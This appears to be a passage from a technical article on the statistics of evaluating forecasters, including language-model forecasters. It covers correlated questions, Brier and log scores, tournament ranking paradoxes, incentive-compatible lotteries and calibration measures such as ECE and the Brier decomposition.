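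Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. Miller shows that averaging the scores of K answers divides this part of the variance by K. Lu asked for five forecasts per question, but all five are scored against the same outcome, so averaging them doesn't reduce the variance that comes from chance in the outcome.

### Correlated questions

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent, but many question sets contain groups that depend on the same events. For example, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox before 2025. Wider spread of the virus would make a yes more likely for many of the countries at once, so the 15 questions contain less information about skill than 15 unrelated ones.

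If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have correlation ρ, then

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a benchmark has 300 questions in 20 groups of 15, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. Dividing 300 by 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.3 = 5.2 gives an effective number of about 58 independent questions, and the true standard error is 2.3 times what an evaluator would get by ignoring the groups. Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the effective number to about 176, because the groups are large.

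The relevant correlation is between score differences, which can be weaker than the correlation between outcomes. For two questions i and j,

Cov(Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = 4dᵢdⱼ Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ)

where d is the gap q₁ − q₂ on each question. If one forecaster gives every country a higher chance of mpox than the other does, all the gaps have the same sign, and one global event decides the whole group. If each forecaster is higher for about half the countries, the covariances largely cancel. Correlated questions therefore do the most damage when the forecasters disagree about the common cause.

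An evaluator can estimate the effect from the results with clustered standard errors. This method multiplies the deviations from the average score difference for every pair of questions in the same group, then adds the products to the usual variance. Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, as if nearly nine in ten of the questions had been removed. The method needs many groups, because the estimated standard error is rough with only 20. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that performs paired and clustered comparisons.

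Metaculus instead gives related questions lower weights. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each has a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three questions together count as 1.5, and fifteen count as 3.75. The formula above also gives 3.75 for fifteen questions when the correlation is about 0.21. Metaculus acknowledges that the weights are a matter of judgement, but an evaluator can set them before seeing any results.

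Metaculus also compared a weighted t-test with a weighted bootstrap. The two methods gave similar results for forecasters with many questions, but the bootstrap's intervals were far too narrow for those with few. For a bot with only five weighted questions, the bootstrap's 95% interval for the average score ran from −4 to 10, while the t-test's ran from −115 to 130.

Forecasts made at regular intervals can be correlated because they overlap in time. If a forecaster predicts four weeks ahead every week, a surprise this week can affect four forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard comparison in economics that *Forecaster's Dilemma* describes, allows for this by including the covariances between nearby score differences, which in this example are those up to three weeks apart.

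### Brier score or log score

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, note that on a yes/no question the difference between two forecasters' scores can take only two values, whatever the scoring rule. Its variance is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between those values. For the Brier score this gives the formula above. For the log score, the distance is the difference between the forecasts' log odds, so

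Var(D) = p(1 − p)(log odds of q₁ − log odds of q₂)²

The log score therefore has a much larger variance when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. The expected penalty for a bad forecast is also larger, so the log score isn't necessarily less efficient. The table gives the number of questions needed for 80% power when one forecaster is perfect.

| True probability | Other forecast | Brier score | Log score |
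|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 785 | 774 |
| 5% | 10% | 597 | 746 |
| 5% | 1% | 932 | 596 |

The choice between the Brier score and the log score hardly matters for probabilities near 50%. For rare events, the log score needs fewer questions to identify a forecaster who understates the risk, and the Brier score needs fewer to identify one who overstates it. For example, if one forecaster says 5% and another says 1%, their average Brier scores are equal when the event happens 3% of the time, and their average log scores are equal when it happens 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, it takes fewer questions to show that the rate is above 2.5% than to show that it is above 3%.

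The normal approximation behind the formula is less accurate for counts this small, so Serafini and colleagues used exact binomial probabilities for earthquakes. They compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% for each of 10,000 map cells. When 0.1% was correct, ten cells were expected to have an earthquake. The Brier score favoured the correct forecast only if at least 13 cells had one (a 21% chance), and the log score only if at least 12 did (a 30% chance). In most of the remaining cases, neither score gave a clear result. When 0.033% was correct, both scores identified it about 15% of the time.

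A theoretical argument also supports the log score. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test of which one it is adds up the differences in their log scores, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In simulations, *Forecaster's Dilemma* found that a Diebold–Mariano test using the log score came close to this maximum power. However, the lemma applies to testing whether a particular forecast is right, and a test of whether two forecasters have equal average scores uses a different cutoff. The Brier score can need fewer questions for a test of equal average scores, as it does in the 10% example.

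### When a gap is too small to detect

A commenter on Bosse's article suggested that if 100 questions aren't enough to tell two forecasters apart, "maybe we don't care about the difference". Bosse replied that being consistently off by ten percentage points matters, and that standard tests often fail to detect even an error that large.

How much a forecast error matters depends on how often people use the forecasts and what is at stake. Suppose a company can pay to prevent a loss, and does so when the cost, as a share of the loss, is below the forecast probability. The true probability is 50% but the forecast is 60%. If prevention costs 55% of the loss, the company pays when it shouldn't and wastes 5% of the loss on average. If prevention costs less than 50% or more than 60% of the loss, the error makes no difference. When costs are spread evenly between zero and the full loss, the average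 waste is δ²/2 of the loss, where δ is the gap between the forecast and the true probability. Here that is 0.5%, or $50 per decision with $10,000 at stake each time. A company that makes ten such decisions can ignore the gap, but one that makes a million would lose $50 million.

The gap also matters more when important decisions depend on probabilities close to the disputed ones. A safety agency that acts on any risk above 3% needs to know whether a disaster has a 1% or a 5% chance, even though it takes hundreds of questions to tell whether the forecaster who says 1% or the one who says 5% is better.

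An evaluator who has to choose between two forecasters can do so without waiting for a significant result. If both cost the same and there is no other evidence about their skill, it makes sense to choose whichever is ahead. In Bosse's 50-question tournaments, this rule would have picked the perfect forecaster over the one with 6.5-point errors 76% of the time. A significance test is more useful when switching is expensive or when the evaluator wants to publish a claim that one forecaster is better.

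Failing to find a difference between two forecasters doesn't show that they are equally good. To show that any difference is small, an evaluator can use an equivalence test, which sets the largest acceptable gap in advance and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) describes one that sets limits on the ratio of two Brier scores. Such tests also need many questions. If two equally good forecasters give probabilities ten percentage points apart for events with a 50% chance, an evaluator needs about 860 independent questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a Brier gap larger than 0.01.

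## Ranking many forecasters at once

When two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, the more accurate one usually scores better. But Aldous found by simulation that the winner of a large tournament may not be one of its most accurate forecasters.

### The prediction tournament paradox

Aldous took the simulated 100-question tournaments described earlier, in which forecasts are too high or too low at random, and entered 300 contestants instead of two. Their errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, so the best contestant was almost perfect and the 100th best was off by about 0.10. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. Aldous calls this the prediction tournament paradox.

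A simpler case, in which all 100 events have a probability of 0.5, shows how this happens. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 every time and gets a total Brier score of 25. Another contestant says 0.4 or 0.6 at random, scoring 0.16 when the forecast is on the right side of 0.5 and 0.36 when it is on the wrong side. Their total averages 26, with a standard deviation of 1.00 (Aldous gives 0.98). They beat the perfect forecaster if they are on the right side for at least 56 questions, which has a probability of about 14%, close to Aldous's estimate of 15%.

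With 20 such contestants, the chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster is about 95%. Adding more perfect forecasters would not help, because they would all score 25. A group of nearly perfect forecasters also has little more chance of winning than one alone, because their forecasts are almost identical and so are their scores.

The same case explains why the winner comes from around 100th place. A contestant with error δ has an average total of 25 + 100δ² and a standard deviation of 10δ. If they are lucky by z standard deviations, their total is

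25 + 100δ² − 10δz

which is lowest when δ = z/20. The luckiest of 40 contestants is typically lucky by about 2.2 standard deviations, and the luckiest of 300 by about 2.9. Luck in that range favours errors between 0.11 and 0.145, which belong to the contestants ranked from about 110th to 145th. More accurate contestants have scores that vary too little for luck to lift them far, and less accurate ones start too far behind.

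Choosing the winner may still do little harm, since an error of 0.10 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. But winning doesn't mean that a forecaster is the best in the field or that their score will stay as good.

The paradox is strongest when the field includes nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 0.05–0.35 and then higher, the more accurate contestants soon became the most likely winners, though by a smaller margin than one might expect. The assumption that errors have no consistent direction also matters. If everyone overestimates probabilities, the most accurate contestant has a fairly large chance of winning, because they do best whenever fewer events happen than expected. If half the field overestimates and half underestimates, one of the most accurate contestants tends to win when the outcomes are balanced; otherwise a biased contestant may win.

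Aldous considers it a more serious flaw that the simulated contestants make independent errors. Real contestants read much of the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Shared errors leave a field of 300 with far fewer separate chances to be lucky, which should weaken the paradox, although Aldous did not simulate this. AI forecasters probably share errors too, since many are built on the same few language models.

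There is also evidence that high scores in real tournaments reflect skill. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% "superforecasters". Aldous quotes a report by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues that this group stayed accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions. If they had reached the top mainly by luck, their accuracy should have fallen. However, the project also grouped them into elite teams, which may have helped.

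The winner of a small contest is much less certain to be skilled. MacKay won by 0.002 in a departmental tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. A convincing margin would have been about 0.02, and MacKay concluded that the win was probably luck. The top 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked only to within three to five places.

### When only the top places pay

The discussion so far assumes that forecasters report what they believe. A proper score makes honesty the best strategy for a forecaster who wants the highest expected score, but not for one who only wants to come first. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which two forecasters predict one event. The first believes its probability is 0.8, and the second believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event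 does not happen, so by their own estimate they have a 20% chance of winning. If the first forecaster reports 0.95 instead, they win whenever the event happens, which raises their estimated chance to 80%.

Some contestants do this deliberately. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games, modelled what competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Zach Stein-Perlman, who placed eighth in another contest, said, "I don't care about expected score, just probability of doing very well" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *who predicted 2022*). *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found the same incentive in Metaculus tournaments that paid only the top few places.

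Knowing the standings gives contestants more opportunity to do this. MacKay's tournament collected forecasts in rounds, and MacKay, who was leading near the end, switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. After the tournament adopted the log score, some players gambled by forecasting the last few games with certainty and finished with infinitely bad scores. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance, which prevents late gambles, but the forecaster in the 0.8 and 0.9 example would still gain by exaggerating.

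### Lotteries that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly optimal if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. A set of yes/no questions has finitely many possible outcomes, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so many different reports must give the same chance of winning.

Their solution is a lottery. For one question and n entrants, each entrant's chance of winning is

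1/n + (1/n) × (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)

These chances always add up to 1. Entrants cannot affect each other's scores, so each can improve their chance only by improving their own expected Brier score, which means reporting honestly.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to forecast an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice says 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the best score wins, Alice never wins. In the lottery, she has a 38.7% chance of winning whether or not the event happens. Bob has a 50.7% chance if it happens and a 10.7% chance if it does not, which averages 30.7%, and Charlie has the same average.

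With several questions, the organizer can average each entrant's chances of winning across the questions and draw a single winner. Entrants still have an incentive to report honestly, even if the questions are related. But with n entrants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. Alternatively, the organizer can hold a lottery on every question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

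The lottery method needs many questions to identify the best forecaster reliably. Suppose one perfect forecaster competes with 99 who are always completely wrong. The perfect forecaster has only a 2% chance of winning each question's lottery, and each rival has about a 1% chance. After 1,000 questions, the perfect forecaster has about 20 wins, but the luckiest rival typically has about 18.

The first proof that this method works required on the order of a million questions for 100 entrants. Frongillo and colleagues reduced the requirement and proposed a softer lottery, in which an entrant's chance of winning is proportional to e^(−ηB), where B is their total Brier score. When η is small, one question barely changes anyone's chances, so entrants gain little by exaggerating. The table applies their formulas to choosing, with 95% probability, an entrant whose expected Brier score is within 0.1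 of the best.

| How the organizer chooses the winner | Questions for 100 entrants | Questions for 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, if everyone is honest | 1,520 | 1,980 |
| Softer lottery | 166,000 | 212,000 |
| One lottery per question | 444,000 | 5,640,000 |

These numbers are enough even in the worst case, so a real contest would usually need fewer. But 0.1 is a loose tolerance. When the best entrant is perfect, someone who is off by 0.3 on every question still falls within it. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 multiplies every number by 100.

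Few organizers would accept these drawbacks. If they can afford to pay every forecaster, they can make each payment a linear function of the forecaster's Brier score, which keeps honesty optimal without a lottery. When the entrants are AI models, an evaluator can also run them with standard instructions, which gives developers less opportunity to tailor the forecasts to a contest.

### When rewarding the top score works

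Contestants have more reason to distort their forecasts when there are fewer questions, according to *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*. Contrary to a common assumption, having many questions does not always make contestants honest. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, showing that a clear leader can gain by being too cautious.

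Suppose one forecaster knows that each of 100 events has a 60% chance of happening, while every rival says 50%. If the forecaster says 60%, they win when at least 56 events happen, which has a probability of 82%. If they say 55%, they need only 53, which has a probability of 94%. Saying 55% therefore improves their chance of winning even though it worsens their expected score.

Monroe and colleagues study a version in which one entrant knows each event's probability and the rest know nothing. If everyone else is roughly honest, the informed entrant does better by moving halfway towards their forecasts than by being honest. Adding questions never removes this incentive, but the benefit becomes tiny because the informed entrant is almost certain to win either way when there are enough questions.

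They also show when two contestants will be nearly honest. Each must be unsure what the other will report and believe that their own chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. One question then changes the gap in total scores much less than luck does. Over such a small change, the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score, as in the lotteries, so maximizing the expected score nearly maximizes the chance of winning. Adding questions strengthens this effect as long as the contest stays close. If one contestant is clearly better, adding questions eventually leaves the other with almost no chance of winning.

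The proof covers only two contestants. Monroe and colleagues expect good forecasters to exaggerate in larger contests, where each has to beat the luckiest of many rivals. They conjecture that the top score can still identify one of the best forecasters, even if the forecasts are distorted. They also suggest showing less information on leaderboards, since contestants who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to be dishonest.

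### Betting on one scenario

Exaggerating on many unrelated questions is risky because some of the exaggerated forecasts will be wrong. If the questions depend on a common cause, one guess about that cause can decide the score on all of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that in September 2024 forecasts American politics and economics in 2025. A good forecaster would estimate each probability under a Republican and a Democratic president, then average the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A system that assumed one candidate would win would have about a 50% chance of looking brilliant.

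Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. A hidden fair coin decides whether all later flips have a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. Before anyone sees a flip, the correct probability of heads is 1/2 for every flip. The table shows the expected log score per flip, where lower is better.

| Forecast of heads | If the chance is 2/3 | If the chance is 1/3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
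| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but is behind one of the gamblers in either case. Over 100 flips, the honest forecaster comes first only if there are between 42 and 58 heads, which has a probability of about 4%. More flips reduce that chance. More hidden coins would help, because nobody could expect to guess them all.

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) extends the softer lottery to questions with correlated outcomes. If each event can depend strongly on up to b others, the number of questions that guarantees a good choice grows with b². With groups of 15, that number would be about 225 times as large. If the events in each group always turned out the same way and the groups were independent, 15 times as many questions would be enough, but the larger figure also covers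 more complicated patterns of dependence.

Even if no model gambles deliberately, when many models have different political or economic biases, the one whose biases match events will tend to rank first. Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether current models bet consistently on one scenario, because the models' answers to related questions often conflict. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each. Changing only the dates when questions resolve would not help if all the forecasts were still made before the same election.

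### Judging the winner

Even if everyone is honest and the questions are independent, the winner's score usually overstates their skill, because choosing the best score also selects for good luck. In the earlier example with 20 contestants who say 0.4 or 0.6, the best total averages about 24.1. That is better than perfect forecasting would achieve, yet the winner's expected total on new questions is 26. The best of 20 equally good entrants is typically lucky by 1.9 standard deviations, and the best of 1,000 by 3.2.

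Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each score towards the field's average:

estimated score = field average + B × (actual score − field average)
B = 1 − (variance from luck) / (variance of entrants' scores)

Suppose 50 entrants have an average Brier score of 0.200 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.010. Then B, the share of the variance in scores that is not due to luck, is about 0.56, and shrinking a winning score of 0.165 toward the average gives an estimate of about 0.181. The evaluator should measure luck in each entrant's score relative to the field, since luck that helps everyone equally does not affect the ranking. Luck has a larger effect on entrants whose forecasts are far from everyone else's, so their scores need more shrinkage, which can change who is first.

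Shrinkage depends on assumptions about the forecasters being ranked. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) mentions a model in which one can roughly infer the top scorers' true errors from the spread of tournament scores, but cautions that the model's assumptions are hard to verify. For example, if a few strong systems are ranked with many crude ones, shrinking every score towards the same average will underrate the strong ones.

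For a more direct check, an evaluator can give the top five entrants new questions and report only the new scores. Luck from the first round won't carry over, provided the new questions don't depend on the same events. Luck will still slightly inflate the highest of the five new scores, but much less than it would inflate the highest of hundreds.

An evaluator who publishes significance tests also has to account for how many there are. Twenty entrants form 190 pairs, so if all were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. If 20 entrants are compared with one baseline, each is tested at the 0.25% level. A difference then has to exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the evaluator needs 1.9 times as many questions to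 keep the power at 80%.

Multiple entries from one developer create the same problem. If a developer submits 20 equally good versions whose scores vary independently by 0.010, the best will look about 0.019 better than it is. Two entries are enough to bet on both sides of an election, and the Kaggle basketball contest allowed each participant two. An evaluator can require developers to name one main entry before the questions resolve, and rank only that one. If other versions compete, the evaluator should count them all when correcting for multiple tests, including any the developer later withdraws.

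## Judging calibration from few outcomes

Luck can distort a forecaster's apparent calibration as well as their ranking. Suppose a forecaster says 70% about each of ten independent events, and each does have a 70% chance. There is only a 27% chance that exactly seven happen. There is about a 30% chance that five or fewer happen, or nine or more, which would put the observed frequency at least 20 percentage points away from the forecast. A forecaster who says 90% about the same events is overconfident, but there is a 15% chance that at least nine happen, in which case the overconfidence won't show in their record.

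### Reliability diagrams

Evaluators usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot how often the events in each bin happened against the bin's average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points get closer to the diagonal as the number of forecasts grows. An overconfident forecaster's points fall below the diagonal at high probabilities and above it at low ones. Randomly misrecorded outcomes produce a similar pattern, because they pull the observed frequencies towards 50%.

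*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) plots such a diagram for EF-8B, a language model that answers forecasting questions and gives a probability that each answer is right. When it gave 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it gave 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. Below 50%, its probabilities were nearly calibrated. The diagram covers 3,020 runs of the model, but runs on the same question are scored against the same outcome, so they provide weaker evidence than 3,020 separate questions would.

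A point on a calibration curve is unreliable when its bin holds few questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three language models with the Metaculus crowd. Its curve for Anthropic's Claude spikes between 50% and 60%, but only three questions fell in that bin, and all three resolved "yes". A calibrated forecaster who gave each of three questions a 55% chance would see all of them resolve "yes" about one time in six.

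The choice of bins also matters. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams looked very different. Their alternative sets the bins automatically. It starts with one bin for each distinct forecast, ordered from lowest to highest. Whenever a bin has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two, and it continues until the frequencies no longer fall from one bin to the next. For a European weather model at Niamey, one resulting bin covered the days when 21 to 42 of the model's 52 runs predicted rain. It rained on 48% of those days.

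### Expected calibration error

Researchers often summarize the diagram in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average forecast in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 forecasts, ten in each of ten equal-width bins, will have an ECE of about 0.10 on average through chance alone. In a bin of m forecasts near p, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m), and its average distance from p is about 0.8 times that. With ten forecasts per bin, the average gap is about 0.06 in the 0–10% bin, 0.13 in the 40–50% bin, and 0.10 over all ten bins. These gaps don't cancel, because ECE counts gaps both above and below the diagonal as positive. With 1,000 forecasts, the ECE is still about 0.03.

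In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for a version of GPT-5.2 with enhanced reasoning. With 300 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. The best model was therefore probably miscalibrated, but the size of its miscalibration is better judged against 0.06 than against zero.

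*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found by simulation that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated forecasters. When the real gap in a bin is large, chance makes the measured gap smaller about as often as it makes it larger. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured one badly miscalibrated language model on random subsets of a test. The average ECE rose only slightly, from 0.240 with 500 test items to 0.263 with 50, probably for this reason. The standard deviation grew much more, from 0.008 to 0.038.

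Wide bins can also hide errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 62% to events that happen 42% of the time and, equally often, 68% to events that happen 88% of the time. In a 60–70% bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) found that an image classifier whose calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins had at least twice that error with finer bins.

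Measured calibration error is too high when there are too many bins and too low when there are too few. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of forecasts, and suggest adding bins only as long as the observed frequencies keep rising from one bin to the next. They tested this by using the measured error to choose how to adjust the probabilities of ten image classifiers. They found the best method for seven classifiers with their measure, and for three with the usual ECE. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test for language models, keeps ten equal-width bins but also reports a smoothed version of the error without bin boundaries.

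### Splitting the Brier score

Calibration is only one part of accuracy. A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how it combines with the others:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n)(q_b − o_b)²
discrimination = Σ (n_b / n)(o_b − o)²
base uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Here q_b is the forecast in bin b, o_b is the observed frequency in that bin, and o is the observed frequency over all questions. The formula is exact if all forecasts in a bin are equal, and otherwise leaves a small remainder.

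Base uncertainty is the Brier score from always forecasting the overall frequency. A forecaster beats that constant forecast only if their discrimination exceeds their calibration error. At Niamey, the European weather model had a discrimination of 0.044, better than the 0.032 of a simple forecast from past rainfall, but its calibration error was 0.066. Its Brier score was therefore 0.266, worse than the 0.244 a constant forecast would have scored.

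Language models can fail in the same way. In the Polymarket comparison in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, the constant forecast scored 0.216 on questions about events after the models' training. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, so their discrimination exceeded their calibration error by 0.024 to 0.033. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234, which is worse than the constant forecast. The comparison slightly favors the constant forecast because it uses the overall frequency, which nobody knows until the questions resolve.

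In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give enough detail to work out every term. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis and state its probability of resolving each one, which had to be at least 50%. After they removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
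|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.267, the discrimination 0.010 and the base uncertainty 0.093. They combine to 0.350, and the reported Brier score is 0.351.

Luck inflates the calibration error because observed frequencies differ from the true ones by chance. For the perfectly calibrated forecaster with 100 forecasts in ten bins, the calibration error averages 0.017, which is larger than the true penalty of 0.01 for being off by ten percentage points on every question. Luck also makes observed frequencies differ between bins, which can look like discrimination.

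Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, propose a correction. The evaluator estimates how much the frequencies vary by chance,

c = Σ (n_b / n) × o_b(1 − o_b)/(n_b − 1)

and then adjusts each term:

corrected calibration error = calibration error − c
corrected discrimination = discrimination − c + o(1 − o)/(n − 1)
corrected base uncertainty = base uncertainty + o(1 − o)/(n − 1)

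The correction doesn't change the Brier score. Suppose a bin has ten forecasts of 70% and five of the events happen. The squared gap between 70% and 50% is 0.04, and subtracting the correction of 0.25/9 = 0.028 leaves 0.012. If seven had happened, the corrected value would have been −0.023. Negative values like this offset the cases in which luck makes the gap too wide. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can remove the bias completely. Part of the difficulty is that the single outcome in a bin with one forecast gives no information about how much the frequency varies.

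In the mathematics example, c is about 0.006 if the bin with one problem is left uncorrected. Correcting for it barely changes the calibration error of 0.267 but halves the discrimination, from 0.010 to 0.005. The evidence that the model was overconfident is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its probabilities distinguished more promising problems from less promising ones. Khaitan and colleagues report that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With nine solved problems, that figure has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

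Recalibrating a forecaster means replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed for it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that subtracting the calibration error from the Brier score overstates how much recalibration would improve the score, because part of the apparent improvement comes from fitting chance variation in the sample.

### Comparing a score with the forecaster's own expectations

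The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test in 1986 that needs no bins. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). The test compares the actual scores with these expected ones:

z = Σ [(y − q)² − q(1 − q)] / √(Σ (1 − 2q)² q(1 − q))

The denominator is the numerator's standard deviation from chance alone. If the forecaster is calibrated and the questions are independent, z is approximately standard normal, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. A large positive value usually means the forecaster is overconfident, and a large negative value usually means they are underconfident.

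Suppose a forecaster says 90% about 100 events and 82 of them happen. If the forecaster is calibrated, the expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, with a standard error of √(0.8² × 0.09/100) = 0.024. The actual score is 0.82 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.81 = 0.154, so z = 0.064/0.024 = 2.7. A calibrated forecaster would get a z this far from zero less than 1% of the time.

The test is weak near 50%, where the factor 1 − 2q is close to zero. Someone who says 50% about everything can never fail it, even if every event happens. Errors can also cancel. A forecaster who says 70% when the truth is 60%, and equally often says 30% when the truth is 20%, has an expected z of zero. It therefore helps to also compare the number of events that happened with the sum of the forecasts. In the mathematics example, z is about 9, while 9 problems were solved against an expected 54, which is about ten standard errors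 too low. The count gives the stronger result because almost half the forecasts were between 50% and 59%. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) modifies Spiegelhalter's test to give more weight to the probabilities that matter most for a decision.

Nikos Bosse, who simulated the two-forecaster contests described earlier, has tried comparing a forecaster's score with the expected score. A perfect forecaster would get a Brier score of about 0.085 on questions whose true probabilities were all about 91% or 9%. If a forecaster scores 0.085 and their own probabilities also imply a score of about 0.085, the good result may simply reflect easy questions.

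For an event with true probability p, the actual score exceeds the forecaster's expectation on average by

(p − q)(1 − 2q)

If the true probability p is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 scores on average 0.08 worse than the forecaster expects, and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.04 better. Bosse simulated sets of 1,000 forecasts and found that exaggerating or understating every forecast mainly changed the expected score, while random errors mainly worsened the actual score. The gap between the expected and actual scores can help diagnose a fault, but it should not be used to rank forecasters, because it is not a proper score and anyone can reduce it to zero by always forecasting 50%.

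### When calibration misleads

One shared cause can make an honest forecaster look badly miscalibrated. In the earlier hidden-coin example from Paleka and colleagues, the right forecast for every flip is 50%, but about 67% or 33% of 100 flips will come up heads. An evaluator who tests the 50% forecast as if the flips were independent will reject the honest forecaster about 93% of the time. A gambler who always says 2/3 will look well calibrated half the time. Outcomes in the mathematics study also shared causes, since one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three.

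Judging forecasts only on dramatic events that happened, such as border disputes that ended in war, favours alarmists. If 1,000 towns each have a 5% chance of flooding, a forecaster who gave every town a 90% chance looks accurate to anyone who checks only the 50 or so that flooded, despite about 950 false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* is named after this problem. Its examples include the praise for economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and the 2012 manslaughter convictions, later overturned, of six Italian scientists after the L'Aquila earthquake.

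The paper also simulates forecasts of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knows the correct distribution, and an "extremist" shifts it upwards by 2.5. Over all cases, the correct forecaster scores better, with a CRPS of 0.46 against the extremist's 2.05. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist scores better, with 0.79 against 0.96. An evaluator who cares most about extremes can use a threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores only for high thresholds but includes every case, so false alarms still count. On this score, the correct forecaster does better again, with 0.018 against 0.575.

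Selecting cases by the forecast, as recommended earlier, does not cause this problem. The mathematics model's overconfidence therefore cannot come from the rule that it list only problems it rated at 50% or more.

A forecaster can also score well on calibration by always stating the base rate, the event's overall frequency, like the earlier forecaster who gave the long-run rainfall frequency every morning. *Calibeating* (2022) shows how much less accurate such forecasts can be, using an example in which it rains on every odd day and no even day. A forecaster who alternates between 100% and 0% and one who always says 50% are both perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

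A less useful forecaster can look better calibrated. Paleka and colleagues describe a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is certain to look perfectly calibrated, because exactly one will win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the rest, and one of the favourites wins. This forecaster looks miscalibrated, because 20% of the favourites and 0% of the rest won, but still has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

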